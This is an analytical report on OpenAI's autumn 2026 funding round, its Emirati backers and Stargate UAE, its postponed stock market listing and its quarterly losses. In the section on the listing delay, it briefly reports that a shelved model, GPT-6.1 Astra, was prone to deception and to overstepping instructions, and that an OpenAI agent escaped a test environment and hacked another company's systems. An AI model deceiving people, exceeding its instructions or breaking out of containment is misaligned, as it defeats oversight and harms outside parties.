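| Nvidia | Chips | 2.9 percent |

The technology-heavy Nasdaq fell by 1.25 percent according to Wheatley, who calls it the index's worst day since mid-August, and by 1.4 percent according to 鲍. The broader S&P 500 lost 0.5 percent.

OpenAI wasn't the only cause of the day's losses. Both indexes had opened lower before the story came out. *U.S. Stocks Close Mostly Lower On Spike In Oil Prices* (2026), a market report from the news agency dpa-AFX, put oil first and concerns about OpenAI's revenue second. But the falls became steeper after the Financial Times published its story, and oil prices don't explain why companies that supply AI data centres did so much worse than the market as a whole. The revenue story probably explains much of that difference, though nobody can measure its exact share of the losses.

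It's less clear that the market should have reacted this way. The correction concerned how much of the money OpenAI keeps, not demand for AI, although the Financial Times described the annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic as perhaps the most important single measure of that demand. Customers were spending as much on OpenAI's models as investors had believed the day before, and somebody still had to buy chips to serve them. Nvidia sells to the cloud companies as well as to those that supply OpenAI, so it shouldn't matter much to Nvidia which of them collects the revenue.

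The falls in Oracle's and CoreWeave's shares were easier to justify. Oracle has a $300 billion data centre deal with OpenAI, and a revenue figure $20 billion lower makes OpenAI's payments less certain. That risk would explain why Nvidia's shares fell least, but not why those of optical parts makers fell most, so some investors were probably just selling anything connected with AI.

A similar sell-off happened in April, after The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's user growth was slowing and that it had missed revenue goals. Oracle fell by roughly 5 percent and CoreWeave by 7 percent, according to Fortune (2026), while SoftBank, a large shareholder in OpenAI, lost nearly 10 percent in Tokyo. Oracle and CoreWeave fell by about the same amount in October, although that news was about an accounting method rather than weak sales. Investors seem to have treated the correction as if OpenAI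 had missed another goal.

On 4 December, after the report that growth had stalled, shares in CoreWeave fell by 12 percent and shares in Nvidia by 8 percent. The falls are harder to interpret because the US Senate had questioned Nvidia's chief executive the day before. But the news about OpenAI was worse this time because its sales had actually fallen short.

The annualised revenue figure fell by 29 percent, but OpenAI cut the valuation it was seeking by only 11 percent, from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, two weeks after the correction. The original valuation was 20 times gross revenue and 28 times net revenue, and the new one was 25 times net revenue. A multiple of 20 on net revenue would have required a cut to $1 trillion. The reduction was perhaps this small because the people deciding whether to invest had seen the $50 billion figure in OpenAI's presentation before the rest of the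 market read about it.

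## The backers: UAE funds, Coatue and BlackRock

In November 2026 a group of funds from the United Arab Emirates was on course to be the round's largest backer, with a commitment of billions of dollars. Coatue, which CNBC had named as the group's co-lead, was discussing an investment of hundreds of millions. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, held talks in October, but Bloomberg didn't name it among the investors a month later.

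The Emirati funds also have an interest in OpenAI beyond the return on their shares. A company tied to them is building a huge data centre in Abu Dhabi with OpenAI as the intended tenant, and OpenAI was negotiating for computing capacity in the UAE while it was seeking the investment.

### MGX and the other Emirati funds

MGX, an Abu Dhabi firm set up in 2024 to invest in AI, is the only member of the group that press reports have named. *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists MGX's founding partners as Mubadala, the emirate's sovereign investor, and G42, an AI company that Mubadala also backs. MGX's chair, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. These ties make an investment by MGX close to an investment by the state.

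MGX already owned OpenAI shares. It bought some in the October 2025 employee sale, and in March 2026 it helped lead the last $10 billion or so of the $122 billion round. Bloomberg named four other leaders for that portion (Andreessen Horowitz, D.E. Shaw Ventures, TPG and T. Rowe Price) and three more firms that were due to take part, including Coatue. An even split among the eight firms would have been about $1.25 billion each. MGX may have invested more than that, but an investment of several billion dollars in the autumn would probably still have been larger.

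On 5 October, Bloomberg reported that MGX and other UAE funds were discussing a joint investment. They might invest up to $10 billion in total, according to a summary by the Chinese financial site 金融界, *传OpenAI洽谈阿联酋资本参与300亿美元融资 多家基金或组建财团注资最高100亿美元* (2026). That would have been a third of the $30 billion OpenAI wanted, and about 0.8 percent of the company at the eventual $1.25 trillion valuation.

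Later reports agree that the group would be the biggest investor but are vague about the amount. At the end of October, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Has $11 Billion Secured* (2026) described UAE-based backers as the likely anchor of the round. A week later, 钛媒体's *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方，软银和Coatue拟各投资数亿美元*, a short item on a Chinese technology site, put the group's commitment at "billions" of dollars. OpenAI had by then cut its target to $20 billion, so the funds would supply half the round if they still invested the full $10 billion.

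It's also unclear whether the $11 billion that OpenAI had received by 6 November included Emirati money. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首期融资110亿美元到账 估值升至1.25万亿美元* (2026), Bloomberg named only Coatue and T. Rowe Price as participants in that first close, and mentioned the UAE group as an investor in the round as a whole. If Coatue paid less than $1 billion, other investors must have supplied more than $10 billion, and the Emirati funds are the only ones reported to have discussed sums that large. But it would be odd for Bloomberg's sources to mention T. Rowe Price and leave out the largest contributor.

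### What Coatue was leading

Coatue is a private American firm, founded by Philippe Laffont, that invests in listed and private technology companies. CNBC named it as a leader of the round, but Bloomberg reported the same day that Coatue was only "in talks to co-lead".

Two weeks later, Coatue and SoftBank were each discussing an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the report relayed by TMTPost (钛媒体), each of which would be less than 5 percent of a $20 billion round. SoftBank committed 75 percent of the money when it led OpenAI's 2025 round.

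The figure of hundreds of millions for Coatue's investment deserves some caution, because 钛媒体 doesn't name the outlet that first reported it. The same item described Coatue as still in talks on 6 November, but Bloomberg reported within hours that it had taken part in the first close. Still, no other outlet gave a figure for Coatue, and it would be strange to report "hundreds of millions" if the firm were about to invest several billion.

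A lead investor usually negotiates the terms and supplies much of the money, but in this round different firms may have done those two jobs. According to Stanciuc, OpenAI was presenting $1.4 trillion as a fixed price in early October, before it had chosen a lead. Someone later got the price down to $1.25 trillion. No one has reported that Coatue did any of the bargaining, but if it did, "co-lead" is a fair description even if it invested only a few hundred million dollars.

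The title of lead investor can also be mostly honorary. A company can fill a round more easily if it can tell hesitant investors that a well-known technology fund is leading it, and the fund gets publicity. OpenAI seems to give out the title fairly freely. The five leaders of the last portion of the March round joined after the price was set, so they can't have had much left to negotiate.

Coatue's only reported gain from OpenAI is the return on its shares, while the Emirati group also has a data centre to fill. If a purely financial investor had negotiated the $1.25 trillion valuation and then put in $5 billion, that would be decent evidence that the shares were worth the price. A few hundred million dollars is weaker evidence, particularly from a firm that already holds OpenAI shares and can value them at the new price.

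### SoftBank and BlackRock

SoftBank's part in this round is tiny compared with the $30 billion it promised in February. The March round diluted its earlier stake from about 11 percent to about 9.4 percent, and the $30 billion added about 3.5 percentage points once paid in full, for a total of almost 13 percent. To keep that share in a $20 billion round, SoftBank would have needed to buy almost 13 percent of the new shares, or about $2.6 billion worth, which is much more than it was discussing.

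The last $10 billion of SoftBank's earlier commitment had fallen due on 1 October, so it may have invested only a small sum because it had little cash to spare rather than because it had lost confidence.

BlackRock is a listed American company that mostly invests its clients' money. Bloomberg reported on 5 October that BlackRock was discussing the round and might invest alongside the Emirati funds. Nobody gave an amount, and BlackRock declined to comment. BlackRock and MGX already run a $30 billion infrastructure venture with Microsoft and Nvidia, and Stanciuc concludes that the two did not appear together here by coincidence. That seems right, but a history of joint investments doesn't show that BlackRock invested in this round.

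The evidence shows only that BlackRock was in talks to invest. Bloomberg's November report listed SoftBank, Sequoia, Founders Fund and Andreessen Horowitz as investors in the round, along with the two firms in the first close and the UAE group. Andreessen Horowitz was the only one of the American institutions Bloomberg had reported in talks a month earlier to appear on the list, which omitted BlackRock, Thrive Capital and the University of California's endowment. The list may have been incomplete, and BlackRock could still join at a later close or invest through the Emirati group.

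### The compute agreement and Stargate UAE

Alongside the investment, OpenAI was negotiating a commercial agreement to secure more computing capacity from the UAE. 凤凰网 attributes this to one person who spoke to CNBC, and the reports give no size, price or location for the agreement.

OpenAI already had a large project in the UAE. In May 2025, President Trump watched in Abu Dhabi as Emirati leaders presented plans for a data centre complex that would need 5 gigawatts of power. OpenAI was to be the first tenant and eventually take 20 percent of the capacity, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). That 1-gigawatt share is called Stargate UAE. Khazna, a G42 company, is building it for OpenAI and Oracle to operate, according to Semafor's *Sam Altman calls off Abu Dhabi visit* (2026).

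Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in the research group's directory of data centres, projects that the site will reach 1 gigawatt in early 2028 at a capital cost of $37.9 billion. Press reports often put the cost of the whole 5-gigawatt campus at $30 billion. At Epoch AI's estimate, five gigawatts would cost about $190 billion, so the $30 billion probably covers only part of the campus or leaves out the chips.

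The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran responded with drones aimed partly at American data centres in the Gulf. The drones damaged Amazon sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain, which were still mostly offline more than six months later. Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps also released satellite footage of the Stargate campus and named it as a potential target, according to The Next Web.

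In September, the Journal reported that OpenAI still hadn't signed a lease and that the deal appeared to have stalled. The Russian news agency ПРАЙМ summarized the report under the headline *OpenAI приостановила планы по аренде центра обработки данных в ОАЭ* (2026), or "OpenAI has suspended plans to lease a data center in the UAE," which is a stronger claim than the Journal's. A tenant can put off signing for many reasons, including to negotiate a lower rent.

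The UAE was also revising the project because of the war, six people told Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). A network of smaller, fortified sites would replace the single campus, as relayed by Stan (2026) in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*. Work continued, and in mid-November Epoch AI still listed Stargate UAE as under construction, with OpenAI as its user. The first 200 megawatts, a fifth of OpenAI's planned share, were due in 2026, according to DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper.

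The October negotiations could therefore have concerned the unsigned lease, extra capacity, or space at the new sites. The lease is the most plausible, because OpenAI had not signed it as of mid-September and five weeks later was negotiating over capacity in the same country with investors linked to the landlord. But CNBC's source spoke of "more" capacity, which could also mean capacity beyond the original gigawatt.

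OpenAI did sign four agreements in Abu Dhabi on 2 November, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, met the crown prince. None of the four appears to be the capacity deal. They mainly cover the use of OpenAI's products by Emirati organisations, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*, and Al-Monitor's *OpenAI's Altman signs UAE energy, government deals amid Gulf funding push* (2026) describe them. Together with the older ties, they give OpenAI a web of relationships with organisations that the Abu Dhabi government owns or backs:

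| Organisation | What it is | Dealings with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| MGX | Investment firm founded by Mubadala and G42 | Owns shares; partner in the wider Stargate venture |
| G42 | AI company backed by Mubadala | Builds and finances Stargate UAE; probably owns its chips |
| Inception42 | Subsidiary of G42 | Distributes OpenAI's models in the UAE for five years |
| Mubadala | Sovereign investor | Will use OpenAI's models to analyse investments |
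| ADNOC | State oil company | Will use OpenAI's agents across its operations |
| Abu Dhabi government | | Uses OpenAI's models to help check permit applications |

### American control over the chips

The UAE needs American chips to deliver whatever OpenAI and the Emirati funds agree. In October 2023, the United States extended its licence requirements for advanced AI chips to the UAE and many other countries, partly to stop the chips from reaching China. The UAE cut all its AI ties with China that year, according to an International Institute for Strategic Studies report cited by the German broadcaster DW.

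The UAE then spent years lobbying for better access, and the Journal reported that the Trump administration eventually gave it the same access as European countries. Epoch AI describes an apparent allowance of 100,000 top Nvidia chips a year for G42, Oracle or both. That sounds more restrictive than European access, so the Journal may have been describing the general policy and Epoch AI the terms for particular buyers. Neither account shows which licence conditions would apply to a new agreement with OpenAI.

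G42 probably owns the chips at Stargate UAE, so permission to import them would matter to OpenAI even though OpenAI isn't the importer. The quota could also limit how quickly the site grows. Epoch AI expects the finished gigawatt to have the computing power of about 2 million H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022. At 100,000 chips a year, three years of deliveries would total 300,000, so each chip would need to be almost seven times as powerful as an H100. This may be feasible, since the newest chips are several times as powerful, but the quota leaves little room for a larger deal unless Washington raises it.

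### The case for Gulf money

The best argument for taking the money is that few other investors have as much. MGX raised close to $50 billion in 2026, according to Stanciuc. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, 1 percent of OpenAI costs $12.5 billion, which rules out most venture capital funds as main backers. A sovereign investor such as Mubadala also has no clients who expect their money back by a fixed date, so a delayed stock market listing is less of a problem for it than for an ordinary fund.

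The UAE also offers land, power and a government that wants the buildings finished. G42 said after the attacks that its "conviction has only deepened", according to The Next Web. Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues likewise found in *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war* that the richest Gulf states were pressing ahead with their plans. At the November signing, Altman praised Abu Dhabi and the UAE for "setting a bold, global standard for AI integration". G42 and Altman both had a commercial interest in promoting the project, but the construction at Stargate UAE partly supports their statements.

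The energy argument is weaker than it was before the war. Gas prices for UAE consumers rose 30 percent in April, and The Next Web concluded that large users such as data centres could no longer count on cheap power even there. Fortified and dispersed sites will presumably also cost more to build than one open campus.

### Influence and tied deals

American regulators have treated Emirati money in AI as a possible national security problem before. Their concerns about ties between G42 and Cerebras, an American chipmaker, delayed Cerebras's stock market listing until May 2026, according to Semafor. But the US government also approved chip sales to the UAE and did not stop Microsoft from investing $1.5 billion in G42.

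A holding of 0.8 percent wouldn't give the UAE much formal say over OpenAI. It would have more leverage from controlling the site, the electricity and perhaps the chips behind a gigawatt of OpenAI's capacity, and could use that control to cause the company serious problems even if it owned no shares. MGX also owns stakes in Anthropic and xAI, so it doesn't depend on OpenAI's success, and OpenAI has to consider what it tells an investor that also backs its competitors.

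If OpenAI takes Emirati money and commits to Emirati capacity, a single war could hurt both an investor and a supplier. DIGITIMES judged that exposing AI infrastructure to the region's persistent tensions is "likely untenable" for technology companies. Some supporters of the Gulf deals had hoped that American data centres would draw the United States further into defending the region. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* argues that this hasn't happened and that Gulf governments are having to deal with the war's economic costs.

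Linking the two deals also makes the share price harder to interpret. Suppose OpenAI were worth $1.2 trillion, the valuation investors offered in September. Emirati funds that put in $10 billion at $1.25 trillion would overpay by about $400 million. That is roughly 1 percent of what Epoch AI expects Stargate UAE to cost, so a slightly higher rent could return that amount to G42 within a few years. Nobody has reported such a trade. But G42 helped to found MGX, and the UAE badly needs its most famous tenant to sign, so the funds could rationally pay more for OpenAI's shares than an investor with no data centre to fill.

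## Why OpenAI put off its stock market listing

OpenAI sought private money in autumn 2026 because it wasn't going to list on the stock market that year. On 25 June, nearly three months before the first report of talks with investors, the New York Times reported that the company was leaning towards listing in 2027. Sam Altman, the chief executive, later said the reason was safety, but the June reports suggest it was price. There is also decent evidence that OpenAI's finances weren't ready for public scrutiny.

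### From 2026 to 2027

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, initially favoured listing in 2027. Reuters reported in October 2025 that she was considering that year, with a filing in late 2026, according to Fortune (2025). Altman came to want an earlier date, though he told a podcast in December that he was "0%" excited about running a public company. In January 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI might list before the end of the year, partly to get ahead of Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). By April the two executives disagreed. The Information reported that Friar thought OpenAI wouldn't be ready in 2026, and that Altman had left her out of some conversations about the company's financial plans, according to *OpenAI IPO* (Malik, 2026).

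OpenAI announced its confidential filing on 8 June in *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026). It said it had not chosen a date and that some of its plans, which it didn't name, were "likely easier as a private company". The filing doesn't commit OpenAI to listing, as The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Files Confidentially for IPO, Following Anthropic’s Move Toward Public Markets* (2026) points out. The same week, Altman told staff to expect a listing "within the next year", according to a report from The Information cited in The Manila Times' *OpenAI expects to go public 'within the next year'* (2026).

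| Date | Source of the news | Expected listing |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Reuters, on Friar's view | 2027 |
| January 2026 | The Wall Street Journal | By the end of 2026 |
| 8 June | OpenAI's filing announcement | Undecided |
| Same week | Altman, to staff | Within a year |
| 25 June | The New York Times | Leaning towards 2027 |
| 19 August | Friar, to staff | 2027 or sooner |
| 11 September | Altman, to Fortune | Not 2026 |
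| 1 December | EconoTimes | First half of 2027 |

EconoTimes' December report, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), presents the new date as another delay and names no source for it. But the first half of 2027 is no later than the timing Friar gave staff in August. It also fits Altman's June message, since a year from then is June 2027. If the report is right, the expected date had hardly changed in six months.

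### Altman's case for waiting

On 11 September, Altman told Fortune that "right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public", given what was happening with safety. When the interviewer pressed him for a year, he ruled out 2026. In *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, Estrada (2026) calls this the first on-the-record confirmation.

Events that week had hurt confidence in AI companies. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then proposed slowing development of the most advanced models and bringing in independent evaluators, and Altman endorsed the plan.

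Altman was more specific in a Bloomberg TV interview on 29 September, which The Straits Times reprinted in part. He said OpenAI was adjusting to a new level of AI capability and the safety work that comes with it. He wanted to make the decisions ahead "without the pressure of being a newly public company", and he expected investors to be patient.

OpenAI had made one of those decisions the day before, on 28 September, when it confirmed that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like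 a good call*, relays from The Wall Street Journal that it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to overstep its instructions in pursuit of a task.

A listing could make such a decision harder. Analysts forecast a listed company's sales partly from the products they expect it to launch. If the company cancels a major launch two days before a new quarter begins, they cut their forecasts and the shares probably fall the same day. Employees who hold shares see the loss immediately, and some shareholders may sue, claiming that managers misled them about the launch. These effects are worse for a company that has just listed, because investors don't yet know how it behaves and its share price tends to swing more. OpenAI's private valuation, by contrast, doesn't change between deals.

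Altman had already made his September argument in June, when he wrote to staff that progress on AI that improves itself might delay the listing, because there could be good reasons to be private while the world changed in surprising ways, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering*. OpenAI had also accepted commercial costs for safety before GPT-6.1. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add tests after concluding that the model's hacking skills could reach the company's "critical" threshold. Over the summer, OpenAI also paused some training after one of its agents escaped a test environment and hacked another company's systems.

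These cases show that OpenAI will sometimes give up revenue for safety while it is private, but they are weak evidence of what it would do once listed. Anthropic had similar worries about safety and listed anyway. OpenAI's structure should also give it more protection from shareholders than most companies have, because the OpenAI Foundation keeps control after a listing unless the arrangement changes. Unhappy shareholders couldn't simply vote out the board, so the pressure Altman described would have to come through the share price and the staff who own shares.

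In *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, Garfinkle (2026) takes the safety fears seriously but wonders whether apocalyptic fears about the future are easier to discuss than present concerns. Jackson thinks dropping GPT-6.1 was probably right, but that a private company shouldn't decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. A listing wouldn't change who makes that decision, but it would require OpenAI to tell outsiders more about the risks, so staying private also has a safety drawback.

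### Holding out for $1 trillion

The June reports gave valuation as a simpler reason for the delay. OpenAI's advisers offered Altman a choice between listing in 2027 at a valuation of $1 trillion and listing sooner at a lower one, according to Quartz (2026), citing The New York Times. Altman reportedly told them that anything below $1 trillion was out of the question. That target was 17 percent above the company's $852 billion valuation in the March round.

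The advisers were worried about SpaceX, which had listed earlier that month. It sold its shares at $135, and within three trading days they had passed $225. By 25 June they had dropped to about $153. Bloomberg also attributed the possible delay to volatile technology shares, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Weighs Delay of IPO as Tech Stock Volatility Rattles Advisers* (2026).

SpaceX is an odd warning, though, because at $153 its shares were still 13 percent above the offering price, and the company kept the more than $85 billion it had raised. The people who lost money had bought in the first days of trading. Many were presumably private individuals, the sort of people OpenAI would have needed to buy its own shares a few months later.

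Rolfes (2026), in *Waiting for $1 Trillion*, an analyst's note from the data firm PitchBook, argues that the choice to wait reveals what management thought the shares would fetch, because a company that expected to get $1 trillion would have gone ahead. That is persuasive, but Rolfes also infers that the stock market would have valued OpenAI at or below the March figure of $852 billion. This doesn't follow, because advisers who doubted that OpenAI could get $1 trillion may still have thought it could get $950 billion. They were also guessing from other companies' shares, since OpenAI had not yet met potential buyers, according to CNBC reporting relayed by Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*.

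### What a listing would make public

A company listing in the United States must publish a registration statement, called an S-1, at least 15 days before its roadshow, when managers pitch the shares to investors. The main part of the S-1 is the prospectus, which includes audited accounts and describes the company's risks, important contracts, largest owners and executive pay. After listing, the company must publish accounts every quarter and report major events within days.

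For OpenAI this would replace a lot of leaks and round numbers. Some of the figures in the middle column come from Rolfes:

| Subject | What outsiders had in autumn 2026 | What a prospectus would add |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Annualised figures that OpenAI wouldn't explain | Audited revenue and the rule for counting sales through partners |
| Computing contracts | A plan to spend about $600 billion by 2030, after earlier talk of $1.4 trillion | What OpenAI has to pay, when, and whether it owes the money if it doesn't use the capacity |
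| Microsoft | A leaked figure of $17.2 billion paid in 2025 | The main terms of the contract, including Microsoft's share of revenue |
| Control | The foundation's general right to govern the company | Its exact voting and appointment rights, and the stakes of other large owners |
| Safety | What OpenAI chose to announce, plus leaks | An account of the main risks that investors can sue over if it is misleading |

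The revenue row alone would have spared OpenAI the autumn's confusion over its $70 billion and $50 billion figures.

Friar seems to have thought that OpenAI needed more time before it opened its books. By the spring of 2026, Rolfes writes, the finance chief was arguing that the size of the company's spending commitments and the burden of public reporting called for a later date. An earlier PitchBook note, *The IPO That Cannot Afford to Wait* (2026), called a listing in the fourth quarter of 2026 unrealistic and pointed out that OpenAI had missed several monthly revenue targets. Growing losses were also on executives' minds in June, alongside the state of the market, according to The New York Times' report as summarised in Morningstar's *What Happens if OpenAI Delays Its IPO to 2027?*

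OpenAI's accounts would have been more awkward to present in autumn 2026, because the prospectus would have led with the results for 2025, a year of heavy losses, just as Anthropic was reporting its first operating profit. A 2027 prospectus would lead with the results for 2026, when revenue has grown quickly but losses have not improved. OpenAI lost slightly more from its operations in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to the quarterly figures in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s CFO told staff it will go public in 2027, or sooner* (2026).

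### How far the explanations compete

Rolfes argues that price held up the listing and rejects the idea that OpenAI wasn't ready, because the filing was in, the banks were at work, and only the price remained open. But two of the reasons for delay that Rolfes ranks highest, the comparison with Anthropic's accounts and the changing story about computing costs, are things a prospectus would expose. OpenAI could have been ready to file the documents and still reluctant to let anyone read them. Investors also pay less for a company whose accounts worry them, so a low price and worrying accounts are largely the same problem.

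Safety is easier to separate from the other two reasons, because it would justify waiting even if the price were excellent. Events in the autumn provide a rough test of whether it mattered. In July, Rolfes calculated that OpenAI would need about $49 billion of annualised revenue to be worth $1 trillion at the multiple investors were then paying for Anthropic, and allowed 12 to 18 months for it to get there. By September, OpenAI was close to that revenue, and private investors had offered to buy in at $1.2 trillion. Altman still ruled out a 2026 listing, even though much of the problem OpenAI had faced in June was gone.

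That is the best evidence for Altman's explanation, but it is not conclusive. An offer from a few funds to buy about 2 percent of the company doesn't show that stock market investors would have paid the same price for a much larger stake. OpenAI's own estimate of its value had also risen, to at least $1.4 trillion, so it may still have been holding out for more than it could get, and its accounts still showed the losses.

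The dates suggest that safety was not the original reason for the delay. OpenAI was already leaning towards a 2027 listing eleven weeks before Altman cited the September alarm about AI. In between, Friar told staff that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", or sooner if the business kept growing fast. PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026) dates the meeting to 19 August, and press accounts of it don't mention safety as a reason to wait.

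However, it would be unfair to read much into Altman's silence about price. American law restricts what a company may say about a planned share sale before its prospectus is public, which is why OpenAI's June announcement was so short. Altman can talk about safety far more freely, but telling a podcast that the company was waiting for a better price would carry legal risk.

Price and the state of its accounts probably explain why OpenAI decided in June not to list in 2026. By September, safety had become another real reason to keep to that decision, and one that sounded better in an interview. Altman could act on it because investors were offering OpenAI money without a listing. He told Fortune that the company felt no pressure to list, and four days later the Financial Times reported that large investors had approached it about a new round.

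### A private round in place of a listing

The October round was meant to raise cash by selling new shares, as an IPO would, but to a much smaller group of buyers. Friar made the comparison in August, when she called the IPO a milestone and "another fundraise", according to CNBC's account of the meeting, which Gizmodo relayed.

OpenAI was seeking much less, though. SpaceX raised more than $85 billion in its listing and Anthropic raised $81 billion, while OpenAI was asking private investors for $30 billion, later reduced to $20 billion. Rolfes cites a company projection that OpenAI's operations would use up about $63 billion of cash in 2027, or nearly $16 billion a quarter. At that rate, $30 billion would last just under two quarters and $20 billion less than four months. One of Bloomberg's sources said in September that the money could let OpenAI put off its listing by a quarter or two, which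 fits these figures.

A listing also lets employees and early investors sell their shares whenever they like after an initial waiting period, but a bridge round does not. OpenAI separately planned a sale of employee shares at the $852 billion valuation. Rolfes says this takes away some of the pressure to list.

The bridge round makes the eventual listing harder in one way, by raising the valuation OpenAI will have to beat with the same losses in its prospectus. In June, Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. If OpenAI listed at that price, an investor who bought at the $1.25 trillion pre-money valuation would lose more than a fifth of the investment, so the June target would now count as a failure.

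### Investor pressure on a private company

Altman assumes that OpenAI faces less pressure from investors while it is private, and in some respects it does. Private investors can't easily sell on a bad day, and there is no public share price to fall when a launch is delayed. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra one day before the press reported that it wanted $1.4 trillion from new investors, a very bad time to announce that a product had failed its tests. Its decision to go ahead anyway supports Altman's claim that a private company has room to make such decisions.

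But a company that spends more than it earns has to keep raising money, and each round gives investors a chance to put pressure on it. OpenAI's private investors reacted only a little more slowly than a stock market would have. In August, some of them were nervous about a run of executive departures and wanted a clearer view of the company's finances, according to The Next Web. In October, prospective investors got the valuation cut by $150 billion. Then GPT-6.2 was poorly received, growth stalled, and OpenAI struggled to fill even the smaller round.

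OpenAI also acted like a company under commercial pressure in September. At its developer event on the 29th, the day of Altman's Bloomberg interview, it launched an always-on agent called Dots and a $500-a-month subscription, and lowered some of the usage limits on its $200 plan.

A listing might even have reduced the pressure. A company that sells shares to the public keeps the cash however far the price later falls. If OpenAI had raised $80 billion by listing in the autumn, it could have cancelled a model and seen its shares drop without immediately needing to win investors back. OpenAI avoided having a daily share price by staying private, but it had to go back to investors within a few months of its largest round ever. Friar had told staff in August that the $122 billion raised in March "gives us flexibility". The first reports of a new round appeared less than four weeks later. Part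 of the March money, including most of Amazon's, had come with conditions or later payment dates.

Some existing owners would also like a listing soon. SoftBank's shares fell by as much as 13 percent the day after the June report. It had taken out a $40 billion bridge loan to pay for its OpenAI investments, according to Quartz, and has to repay it in March 2027. Listed shares are easier to borrow against than private ones, so SoftBank has good reason to want the listing before then rather than later in the first half of 2027.

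## OpenAI's losses, computing bills and need for cash

OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the $30 billion it first sought in the autumn would cover less than seven months of losses, and the $11 billion it had received by 6 November would cover less than eleven weeks. But an operating loss isn't the same as cash spent, and OpenAI still had tens of billions of dollars in the bank, so it was further from running out of money than these comparisons suggest. It needs cash mostly for the computing capacity it plans to buy over the rest of the decade.

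### The $13.5 billion quarter

The $13.5 billion comes from a Financial Times report at the start of December. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, relays it as the operating loss for "last quarter", including pay in shares. That means July to September. The Wall Street Journal had already reported an "adjusted" operating loss of $10.9 billion for those months, and according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), the adjustment left out $2.6 billion of share-based pay. The two add up to $13.5 billion. (The same number appears in a letter to OpenAI from US Senator Elizabeth Warren, but there it is the company's net loss for the first half of 2025.)

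The table shows adjusted losses for the year so far. The first quarter's margin comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI burned through $1.22 per dollar earned*, and the other losses come from Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). The costs in the last column are the sum of revenue and loss.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Adjusted operating loss | Loss per dollar of revenue | Costs, without share-based pay |
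|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $5.7 billion | about $7 billion | $1.22 | $12.7 billion |
| Second | $6.7 billion | $10.1 billion | $1.50 | $16.8 billion |
| Third | $10 billion | $10.9 billion | $1.09 | $20.9 billion |

OpenAI lost more in total in the third quarter than in the second, but less per dollar of sales. Costs rose by about $4.1 billion in each of the two quarters. Revenue grew by $3.3 billion in the third quarter, up from $1 billion in the second, so the loss increased by much less.

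If costs keep rising at this pace, OpenAI's revenue has to grow by more than $4 billion every quarter for its loss to shrink. It probably won't grow that much in the fourth quarter. With annualised revenue flat at about $50 billion, quarterly revenue would be around $12.5 billion, and the adjusted loss would grow to about the same amount.

### Losses that cost no cash

An operating loss counts every cost of running the business, including those the company doesn't pay in cash. When OpenAI gives an engineer $1 million of shares, it records that amount as a cost but pays no cash. The other shareholders bear the cost, because each owns a slightly smaller part of OpenAI. At the third quarter's rate, staff receive more than $10 billion of shares a year, which is half of what OpenAI was trying to raise from investors by December.

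OpenAI also has credits for Microsoft's data centres, and using them adds to its costs but takes no cash. Sometimes a company spends cash before it records the cost. If it buys servers, it pays for them at once but spreads the cost in its accounts over the years it uses them.

OpenAI's loss for 2025 varies widely depending on the measure used. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, reported from audited accounts that OpenAI lost about $38.5 billion that year. Its operating loss was $20.9 billion. Excluding non-cash items, the loss was about $8 billion, according to Financial Times figures cited in The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026).

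The largest of those items was an accounting charge of roughly $30 billion. Until OpenAI restructured in late 2025, its investors held rights that could convert into shares, and American accounting rules treated those rights as a liability. The liability grew as OpenAI's valuation rose, and OpenAI had to record the increase as a loss, which made up much of the $38.5 billion total. Investors no longer hold those rights, so the charge shouldn't recur.

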